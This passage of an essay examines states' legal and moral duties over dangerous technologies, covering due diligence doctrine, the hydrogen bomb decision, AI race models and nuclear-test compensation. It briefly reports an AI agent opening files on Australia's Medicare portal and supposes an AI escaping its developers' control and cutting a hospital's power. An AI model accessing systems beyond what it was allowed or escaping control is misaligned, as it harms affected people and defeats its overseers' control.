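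During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which raided the North's merchant shipping for the Confederacy. The United States later demanded damages. Britain claimed that it had owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States argued for care in proportion to what was at stake. The arbitrators, who decided the case in Geneva in 1872, leaned towards the American view. They criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they are too weak. By that reasoning, a government can't excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it no power over a private firm. The United States won the case, but the precedent could now be used against it, because several of the leading AI companies are based there.

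In 1986, a fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine. The company Sandoz had stored the chemicals, but the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough.

### A duty that begins before the harm

For a long time it was unclear whether a careless government broke the law if no harm resulted. Pemmaraju recounts that Robert Quentin-Baxter, who first led the Commission's work on hazardous activities, proposed that failing to take the required steps should not by itself give other states a right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that proposal but would still have let an affected state seek redress only after harm had occurred. According to Brunnée's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the Court seemed to take a similar view in two disputes between Latin American neighbours. If this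 were the law, the duty would be worthless against extinction, because no state would be left to seek redress.

The Court's unanimous climate opinion of July 23, 2025, removed most of the doubt. The judges held that the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm to the environment. A state that fails to take appropriate action may be committing a wrongful act "whether that act causes harm or not". Other states must prove harm to get compensation, but not to demand that the careless state stop.

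The judges also held that a state must take more care as the possible harm becomes more probable or more serious, so even an unlikely catastrophe can call for a great deal of care. They included precaution in due diligence, which means a state must act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The Court agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This would be very useful to people worried about a technology whose danger nobody can calculate, because a plausible indication doesn't have to include a number.

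The Court held that the duty applies to the climate, rejecting several governments' argument that it did not because the damage is global and comes from countless sources. It also held that each state owes the duty to all the others, so Malawi, for example, can object to a breach even if it has suffered no special injury. Brunnée infers that every duty to prevent harm is owed to all states. That is a natural reading, although the judges were discussing the environment, including the climate.

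*The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) identifies states' duty to regulate private companies as a "golden thread" in the opinion. A government that does not stop its companies from causing damage may therefore be responsible for that failure.

An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. It doesn't settle a dispute, and states don't have to obey it. But as Foster explains, such opinions often clarify law that is already binding, and the duty to prevent harm binds the United States even outside the Paris Agreement on climate change. An advisory opinion can't bring a government before a judge. The Court hears disputes only between states that have agreed to its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts that jurisdiction in general. Malawi has gained a right to complain about these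 two countries but probably has no court to hear the complaint.

### The case for a duty to regulate AI

None of these rulings mentions AI. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but it does not specifically deal with human extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law obliges states to act against that danger anyway.

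Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists have not agreed on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and that most experts who warn of it do not claim that it is likely. They rely on precaution, which they regard as a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk to humanity. If they are right, a government can't use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, since extinction is irreversible. They also draw on the right to life in human rights law, which forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from other threats to their lives. Combining the two, they conclude that states must protect people even from unproven threats, and so must regulate the development of AI.

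This avoids the problem with Häggström's demand that companies produce a convincing estimate of the risk, because the duty applies even if nobody has estimated the risk. The argument is still hard to win in court.

One reason is that the legal status of precaution is unsettled. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate its exact legal contours, but lawyers also disagree about whether it is a principle of general international law at all. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide that question in a 1998 dispute about hormone-treated beef. The 2025 opinion strengthens the case for a legal duty of precaution, but only as part of a duty to protect the environment. It would be odd for the law to require caution about a river but not about the survival of everyone who drinks from it. That is a strong moral argument, but customary law depends on what states do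 and accept as law, and few governments, if any, have said that the law already obliges them to prevent extinction by AI.

Governments and courts disagree about whether a state must protect the right to life of people abroad. Under the main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, each state promises to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this as excluding people abroad. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2018 that a state also owes the right to life to people abroad whose lives its activities affect directly and foreseeably. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said a state can be responsible to people abroad when it controls the activity that harms them, but in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries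 over their emissions. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

A government has to protect its own citizens' lives, and it can't save them from human extinction without saving everyone else, so borders matter less when the risk is extinction. But the government would still count only its own citizens' deaths when it weighed that risk, and the argument doesn't extend to dangers that fall mainly on people abroad.

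### Does an environmental rule cover software?

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment, so they would not exclude an AI disaster because its victims were human. But the harm must come from an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase the Commission used to keep out the effects of economic and monetary policy. It explained that the harm must follow from the physical nature of the activity, by a law of nature, and not from "an intervening policy decision". In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that the government fires the weapons at someone.

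This clearly leaves out the call-centre workers in Manila who may lose their jobs to AI. It is harder to say whether it covers an AI system that escapes its developers' control and cuts the power to a foreign hospital. The victims' lawyer could compare the system to a leaking tank, because the harm followed from how it worked and nobody chose the result. The government's lawyer could reply that the harm came through a long series of instructions and choices, which is more like firing a weapon than storing one. The Commission had no reason in 2001 to consider machines that make choices. The victims seem to have the better argument, because the Commission meant to exclude harm caused by government policy, and a runaway system is an accident.

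*Corfu Channel* may avoid the problem, because the rule in that case protects other states' rights in general. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. UNIDIR reports that governments still disagree on whether it is also binding law, and on how much a state must know and how bad the harm must be for it to apply.

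In 2025 the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic and appointed the New Zealand lawyer Penelope Ridings to lead the study. In her first report, which UNIDIR dates to April 2026, she traces the idea from the nineteenth century and acknowledges that its legal character is unclear. In *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, a lecture summary, Ridings (2026) says scholars have moved from seeing due diligence as a duty in its own right towards seeing it as a standard for judging how well a state performs some other duty.

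If due diligence is a duty in its own right, it could apply to an AI data centre as easily as to a smelter. If it is only a standard for carrying out other duties, it applies to AI only where such a duty exists, and there may be none for software that does no physical damage.

The Commission is in no hurry to choose. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, agreed with Ridings that it was too early for a firm answer and warned against using environmental law as a template for all other fields. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had already abandoned a similar study because it could not find a method that worked across different fields. Oyarzábal also asked the Commission to examine more closely what states ought to have known. He argued that as technology makes governments better able to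 notice danger, others are entitled to expect them to notice more.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI program that chooses its own steps to complete a task, opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident was tiny compared with the disasters Druzin and colleagues have in mind, but it involved a private company in one country and a government system in another, which is the situation the law would have to handle.

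The 2001 articles would probably not help Australia, because opening a file has hardly any physical consequences. The harm also has to be significant, which the Commission took to mean a real and objectively measurable injury to something like health, industry or property. If the files held patients' records, the loss of privacy could matter a great deal to those patients, but it is not the sort of injury the Commission described. The claim would be much stronger if an agent had altered prescriptions and people had died.

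Australia could argue instead that an intrusion into a government system violates its rights as a state, and that the United States must not knowingly allow this from its territory. It would then have to show that the United States knew about the intrusion. According to UNIDIR, the UN experts agreed in 2021 that this duty applies only if a state is aware of the wrongful act or has been notified of it in good faith, and they did not ask states to monitor all activity on their networks. An agent can open a file long before any official hears about it. The experts were also thinking of malicious conduct, but an agent can get into a system without anyone intending it.

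Australia would have a stronger complaint if it happened again. Once a government knows that agents built on its territory can get into another country's systems, it can foresee the next intrusion, and doing nothing starts to look like a lack of care. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that international law should judge AI-enabled cyber operations by their foreseeable effects, since it may be impossible to find a human intention behind them. He was writing about systems that states use themselves. A state answers much more directly for its own armed forces than for a private company, but his point about foresight applies to both.

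Australia could then ask what rules the United States had made for companies like OpenAI, and whether anyone enforced them. The reasoning in the *Alabama* case would make it hard for the United States to defend itself by saying it had no such rules. If the Commission's approach to hazardous activities applied, the United States would also bear more of the burden of proof than Australia. None of this would give a court the power to make the United States reply.

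### When a state's survival is at stake

The Court's advisory opinion of July 8, 1996, on nuclear weapons leaves a larger gap. The judges recognised that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries, but they did not believe that states had meant their environmental treaties to take away the right of self-defence.

The judges of the International Court of Justice concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but said they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with "the very survival of a State" at stake. The vote on this was seven to seven, and the Court's president broke the tie. Some of the judges who voted against thought the answer was too permissive, and others thought it was too strict.

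A government in a hurry to build a dangerous technology would be stretching the opinion if it relied on it, because the judges were considering a state already fighting for its existence, not one that fears falling behind. They also left open whether even that state could lawfully use nuclear weapons, so the opinion gives nobody permission. Earlier in the opinion, they observed that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation. A state that uses such a weapon to save itself may be risking the survival of every other state, including some that have no part in the war.

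## Does a rival's progress justify going ahead?

A government that only fears falling behind can't claim that its survival is at stake, but it can argue that going ahead is better for people abroad. Suppose a worse government is building the same technology and won't stop. If the first government holds back, people abroad will face much the same danger, and if they survive it, they will live in a world that the worse government dominates. Restraint then protects nobody, so a government that cares about people abroad should try to win.

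The argument that a rival's progress justifies going ahead has persuaded many conscientious people. It combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first, replaceability, is that the technology will arrive whether or not this state builds it. The second is that the state may defend its own people against a rival who has the technology. The third is that outsiders would also be better off if this state won the race.

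### "Someone else will build it"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses the job, it will go to a man who would pursue the work much more zealously. A utilitarian would tell him to take it. Williams thought the answer was less obvious, because people care about what they do themselves as well as about the outcome. George could take the job and work slowly, but a state that joins a race to stop a rival from winning can't, so it may add to the danger even if the rival would have gone ahead anyway.

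Governments can also be wrong about a rival's progress. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the British and American projects, but Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort, as Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The Soviet project was still small in May 1945, when its leaders asked for only another 400 people, Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in one way or another.

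Physicists in several countries had been following the same lines of research before the war, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually. But even if somebody will build a weapon within several decades, that doesn't mean somebody will build it within the few years that a government is deciding about. The American bomb also greatly sped up the Soviet one.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Within weeks a group of American physicists and politicians was pressing for a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super and expected to be hundreds of times as powerful. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, quote a letter that Edward Teller sent round Los Alamos that October. If the Russians demonstrated a Super first, he wrote, "our situation will be hopeless". Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, two physicists from Berkeley,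 told a senator that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Their evidence was that Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist, was a leading expert on light elements, and that a country with few atomic bombs had every reason to try for something bigger. (Kapitsa had in fact left the Soviet bomb project years earlier, after quarrelling with the head of the secret police.)

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked the scientists on its General Advisory Committee what the Super would cost and what military value it would have. Eight of the committee's nine members, including its chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, met over the last weekend of October. They gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but no member would endorse a rush to build it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

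Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They thought the dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage, and they feared what the fallout from even a few such bombs might do to the whole world. They also argued that the Russians might not succeed within ten years and that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Russians did build a Super and use it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. The six also hoped that an American refusal would set an example.

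Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the world that it was wrong to start developing one, and to invite other nations to solemnly pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon before it could rely on it, and existing instruments would very probably detect the test. An American aircraft had just picked up debris from the Soviet atomic bomb. They also argued that if a country cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

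The committee considered foreigners, though nobody had asked it to. Fermi and Rabi wrote that a human being has individuality and dignity even "if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country". However, the committee gave its advice in secret, so neither people abroad nor American voters heard it.

The advice had weaknesses. Galison and Bernstein point out that Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, which implies that the United States would need a Super if the Soviet Union had one. Yet both groups had written that atomic bombs were an adequate reply to one. The members also did not explain why they had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947 but turned against it just when others wanted to speed it up.

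The commissioners split three to two against the Super, and President Truman appointed three senior officials to advise him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had already told him that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. On January 31, 1950, the three advisers recommended going ahead. Truman asked if the Russians could do it, and all three nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes, according to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

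Truman asked what the Russians could do, but he never asked what they might agree not to do. Bundy thinks he made the right choice between the options his advisers gave him, but those options didn't include the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed. The officials who prepared the advice produced no study of it, and there is no record that anyone asked either of them to say more about it.

### Would Stalin have held back?

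Stalin probably would not have given up the hydrogen bomb of his own accord. Soviet scientists had started work on it well before Truman's decision. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the group that included Andrei Sakharov to June 1948. Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, remembered having "no doubts as to the vital importance of creating a Soviet superweapon", as Drell quotes him in *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger*. He also wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, would have taken an American renunciation for either a trick or stupidity, and pressed on either way. Holloway reached a similar view in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

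This is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint. During the committee's weekend meeting, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that if the United States didn't build the Super, the Soviet Union wouldn't either, and he seems to have been wrong. The evidence is weaker against a pledge, which relied more on detection than on Stalin's goodwill. Stalin might well have refused a pledge too, since it would have preserved a large American lead in atomic bombs. Bundy himself doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted.

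But asking would have carried little risk. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a true superbomb in November 1955. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, compared the two programmes and concluded that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet test and still had time to catch up. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he judged the committee's opposition to have been basically correct. Bundy finds this persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who had held back and then seen a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage. That gives a president reason to be afraid, but it does little to justify the decision to people in other countries, such as Peru.

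Soviet leaders were racing against an American hydrogen bomb programme that hardly existed. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, they took reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort and added the team that Sakharov joined to their own programme. Teller later recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on the Super, the planned American hydrogen bomb, between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months.

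### Supreme emergency and the bystander

The best-known argument that a threatened nation may do terrible things to innocent people comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he borrowed Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is imminent and extraordinary in kind. Britain faced one in 1940 and 1941. A Nazi victory was close and would have been a disaster for much of humanity, and only bombers could reach Germany. Walzer thought Britain was then permitted to bomb German cities, although this violated the rights of the civilians it killed and the leaders responsible would bear guilt for it. The emergency passed once the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, and most of the bombing came after that. He did not think the bombing of Hiroshima was justified.

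Truman could not have met this standard in January 1950, when nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Few states in a race would meet it, because they join to prevent a danger that is still some years away. A state that waits until the danger is imminent may have waited too long, and Walzer himself wrote that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. But a permanent emergency would always permit governments to override people's rights, and the concept was meant to permit this only very rarely.

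Whether a state may go ahead also depends on whose rights it overrides. If a gunman is chasing a woman, she may shoot him, because he is attacking her. She may not escape by driving over a cyclist who is in the way. A state that builds a hydrogen bomb to deter its rival is defending itself against the rival, but if the tests spread fallout over Peru, Peruvians are in the cyclist's position. The woman may not shoot even the gunman if she can get away safely by locking a door.

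A defender of the race could reply that the gunman endangers the cyclist too, so outsiders would be better off if the right side won. That was surely true for most Europeans in 1940. But each side usually believes that it is the right one. Sakharov thought his bomb was good for the balance of power throughout the world, and Truman had appointed himself a trustee of the atom for mankind. Outsiders may disagree with both. In April 1954, a month after the American Bravo test, the Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called on both sides to stop testing.

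### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to show how careful competitors can end up taking large risks. In its model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, a disaster ruins everybody.

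A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that skill can fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and that nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice, each team sets its safety at μ/(n × e), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, safety is a half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and each thinks the other's victory only half as bad as a disaster, both take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because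 winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

The model's most surprising result is that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's skill. The leader's safety level can then be no higher than its lead divided by e, or the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which builds on this model, finds that rivals cut more corners when they learn that they are close, but compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Under most assumptions, it also finds that a race is as dangerous or more so when a small lead is more likely to decide it.

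In these models, each team makes the best choice it can given what the others are doing, yet the outcome is much worse than if they had all been careful. Much of the harm comes from enmity between teams, which depends partly on what people believe. A government that tells its engineers that defeat would be as bad as extinction gives them a reason to take fewer precautions. Outsiders who don't much mind which side wins would want every team to take full precautions. The model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include agreements between teams, so it can't show whether one would hold.

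### What the argument depends on

A choice between racing and letting the rival go ahead alone leaves out a third option, in which both states hold back and each can check on the other. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a worldwide catastrophe is 10 per cent if both states race, 8 per cent if only the rival goes ahead, and 1 per cent if both hold back with such checks.

Replaceability is mostly true in this example, since the rival's project alone would create a risk of 8 per cent. But joining the race still adds two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths, and the state needs a benefit that outweighs them. Suppose the rival is sure to win if nobody else competes, and each side wins half the time if they race. Racing then lowers the chance that humanity survives under the rival's domination from 92 to 45 per cent, a drop of 47 points. That is worth the added risk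 to anyone who thinks that living under the rival instead of the other state would be more than about 4 per cent as bad as a catastrophe (2 divided by 47). Most Americans and a great many Poles would have thought so of Stalin, but a Peruvian who expected to be pushed around by whichever side won might not have.

The calculation changes if the rival is racing mainly out of fear. If there is an even chance that the rival would stop when the other state stopped, holding back alone carries a risk of about 4.5 per cent, less than half the risk of a race.

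Mutual restraint brings the largest gain, cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Seeking it may take time that the rival could use to get ahead. Suppose a failed attempt raises the risk from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The attempt still lowers the expected risk if its chance of success is more than about 5 per cent, because the nine-point reduction from success is so much larger than the half-point increase from failure. A government that dreads the rival's victory would want better odds, since the delay could also let the rival win.

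The race argument, even if it is sound, seems to create a duty to look for an agreement first. A state can't justifiably say it had no choice unless it has tried to find one, just as the woman must try the door before she shoots. If the rival refuses, or if neither side can check on the other, the 1 per cent option doesn't exist and the state is back to choosing between 10 and 8 per cent. Fermi and Rabi could rely on instruments outside Soviet territory for verification because a hydrogen bomb needs a test that scatters debris, but training an AI system leaves no such debris in the air.

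### Winning the AI race

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan argues mainly that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Common Dreams (2026), in an opinion piece hostile to the policy, reports that the White House adviser David Sacks defended the plan by saying that the United States must win to remain the leading economic and military power. This argument is mostly about what Americans stand to gain. The plan objects to Chinese influence over international standards, but it does little to show that people in third countries would be safer if America won.

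An executive order that November compared the task's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The comparison is awkward because Germany, the Manhattan Project's competitor, had dropped out of the race.

On September 13, 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. He replied that America was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. But being ahead is a poor reason to hurry, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead lets the leader be careful.

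Chinese leaders have talked more in public about cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026. Such statements are easy to make, and since 2017 China's official goal has been to lead the world in AI by 2030. Still, the government's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, was mainly about spreading AI through industry and public services. If Chinese leaders are not trying to be first to superintelligence, the United States could be repeating its mistake about Germany, and by going ahead it might also persuade them to start.

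The research institute RAND has proposed that the United States commit itself neither to a race nor to a halt. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which is to spend money now on keeping options open. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.) RAND describes seven possible strategies, among them American dominance, joint development with China and a verifiable global halt. The choice between them depends on five unknowns:

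- how close AI is to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits;
- whether people and advanced AI can live together in a stable way;
- whether states can agree to hold back;
- whether one state can gain a decisive lead;
- whether a state can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad.

The race argument assumes most of these facts. RAND recommends that the government develop ways to verify an agreement before one exists, which would make an offer of mutual restraint more credible. But its stated purpose is both to secure American advantage and to ensure that humanity survives. A halt might improve humanity's chances of survival at the expense of American advantage, so an outsider would want to know which aim takes priority. Clark compares present American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

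Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. Common Dreams reports that one of his two reasons for urging a slower pace was that Anthropic's AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working permanently inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed. The proposal is closer to Fermi and Rabi's than to Conant's, because Anthropic makes one concession alone and leaves the greater sacrifice, slowing down, to be settled with its competitors.

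Vice President JD Vance called companies' pleas for government regulation a Trojan horse. The suspicion is partly reasonable, since regulation can protect leading firms, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Other critics deny that anyone can win the race. When a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark called such a race "a suicide race". If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. In the invented example, the state's even chance of winning would then be worth nothing, leaving only the two extra points of risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on its data centres, so it might never get to use its lead.

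In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson, who wants arms control for AI, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the United States and China and another between about five American companies (Ferguson, 2026). Fear of China doesn't justify one American company cutting corners to beat another. The US government could restrain the race between the companies without China's consent by setting the same safety rules for all of them.

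## What does a state owe the people it has put at risk?

A state that was right to go ahead may still owe something to the people it endangered. If the woman fleeing the gunman swerves and breaks the cyclist's leg, most people would expect her to pay his hospital bill, even if they thought she had no choice. Similarly, a state that builds a dangerous technology could owe outsiders repair for any harm it does them, and also a share of what it gains. Governments have long experience with repair, while the claim to a share is newer and more disputed.

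### Sixty-seven tests in the Marshall Islands

In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands in the central Pacific, to leave for a while so that the United States could test atomic bombs there for the good of mankind. They left, and no community has lived there since, except during a failed return in the 1970s. By 1958 the United States had exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands. The UN human rights office puts their combined force at more than 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026).

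The United States held the islands in trust during all but the first two tests. The UN Security Council had put it in charge of them on April 2, 1947 (Tahiti Infos, *Essais nucléaires américains*, 2026), and the trusteeship agreement required it to protect the inhabitants' health and land. The islanders weren't American citizens, but they had no other government to look after them, so the United States was, in Goodin's terms, their lifeguard.

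The Bravo test of March 1, 1954, was more than 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A Marshallese campaigner quoted in *Marshall Islands nuclear legacy threatens Pacific communities decades later* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) said that children on the atolls downwind mistook the fallout for snow and played in it, and that their skin burned and their hair fell out. American doctors then studied the islanders in a secret project. That April the Marshallese petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but its Trusteeship Council let the testing continue.

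In 1986 the Compact of Free Association made the islands a sovereign state with economic and security ties to the United States. The United States paid $150 million under the compact in "full and final settlement" of all claims, and the two governments set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal to decide who should receive what. The tribunal awarded more than $91 million for injuries and $2.3 billion for damage to property. Together these awards came to about sixteen times the original fund, which ran out by 2009 (Briscoe 2025). Most of the injured received most of their money, but the tribunal paid less than $4 million towards the property awards. American courts refused to order the government to pay the rest.

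The awards may have been too high. *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* (Lum, Thomas and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US Congress, describes the tribunal's general method as reasonable but reports that it used inflated rents and overestimated how much land people lost and for how long. But even if half the property awards were unjustified, the rest would be more than seven times the fund.

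Compensating people for injuries raised the difficulty that Hansson described with leukaemia. The US National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests would cause about 530 cancers among 14,000 exposed islanders, in addition to some 5,600 that would have occurred anyway. Nobody can tell which cancers the tests caused, so the tribunal compensated everyone with certain types of cancer. This meant paying some people whose cancers the tests had not caused, but the alternative was to pay nobody.

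The settlement allowed the Marshall Islands to ask for more compensation if new injuries came to light that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that made the original sum "manifestly inadequate". In the early 1990s the United States declassified records showing that fallout had spread much further than it had admitted. The Marshallese government asked for more in 2000, and its requests add up to about $3.3 billion, most of it for fifty years of health care. The United States, which had kept those records secret during the negotiations, also judged the request, and in 2004 its State Department replied that the request did not qualify.

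Congress treated Americans differently. In 1990 it set aside $100 million for citizens whom the Nevada tests or work in the weapons programme had made ill. When claims exceeded the money, Congress added more, and by 2023 the total was over $2 billion (RNZ, 2023). The American programme covers many more people, so its larger total is not unfair in itself. But Congress expanded the American fund to meet the claims, while in the other case it let the size of the fund limit the claims. Favouring one's own citizens is a poor excuse for this difference, because paying for harm one has done is not the same as helping strangers.

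In 2023 the United States and the Marshall Islands signed new agreements as part of a $2.3 billion economic package. The draft law included $700 million for a trust fund, and the Marshallese negotiator told reporters that his country wanted to use it for people who had suffered from American nuclear or other military activities (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands*, 2023). The United States maintains that it has settled every claim and has given the affected communities more than $600 million. By 2004 it had put the figure at $531 million. Marshallese officials object that much of that money paid for research that served American interests.

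On October 1, 2026, with the American seat empty, the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council that the Marshall Islanders still had no just settlement. It asked the United States to provide health care and release its remaining secret records, according to Reuters' *UN urges more US action on Marshall Islands nuclear legacy*. Fakti's *UN calls on US to provide more aid to Marshall Islands* reports that the United States had set aside $10 million in 2024 to make records easier to consult, but only those it had already declassified.

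### A satellite and a reactor

On January 24, 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6 million of this from the Soviet Union, which paid C$3 million in 1981.

Canada relied partly on the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which requires a state that launches an object into space to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the state took every reasonable precaution. This applies even if a private company launched the object from the state's territory. Hardly any other treaty makes a state itself pay for a lawful activity that goes wrong. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, either can ask for a claims commission, but its decision binds them only if both have agreed to be bound.

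Chernobyl did far more damage in 1986, and the Soviet Union paid foreign countries nothing. Sámi herders in Sweden had to throw away large amounts of reindeer meat, and Britain restricted the sale of some Welsh sheep until 2012. Governments compensated their own farmers. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the treaties on nuclear accidents, and its officials argued that foreign governments had taken unnecessary precautions. Several governments considered a formal claim, but none made one.

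Everybody knew where the pollution had come from in both cases, and the same government was responsible. The main legal difference was that the Soviet Union had promised in advance to pay for damage from falling satellites. Such a promise is easier to get before an accident, when no government knows whether it will be paying or claiming. The Space Liability Convention also spares the victim from proving carelessness, which is very hard when the other government holds the records. But C$3 million was a trivial sum for a superpower, so we can learn little from Cosmos 954 about whether a state would keep such a promise if it were expensive.

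The Marshall Islands case also shows that someone other than the state that owes compensation should decide the amount and be able to collect it. An AI accident might also have no obvious culprit, unlike the other cases, because a program can run on computers in several countries at once.

### When the damage exceeds the debtor's means

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as repair it, because someone who must pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. But that reason is limited by how much they can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so spending $1 billion to remove the risk would be well worth it. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it would save money by leaving the risk in place.

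A government has more money than a company, but not enough to cover every disaster. If a technology destroyed a year's worth of the world's output, full compensation would cost nearly four times what the United States produces in a year. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation, which is also a problem for Nozick's scheme.

The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts charge AI companies extra for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. A company would then pay for the larger risk while it still existed and had money. This could work well for dangers that cause minor accidents first. It would not have helped with the feared risk that the Trinity test might ignite the atmosphere, because there was no smaller accident to charge for.

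### The claim to a share

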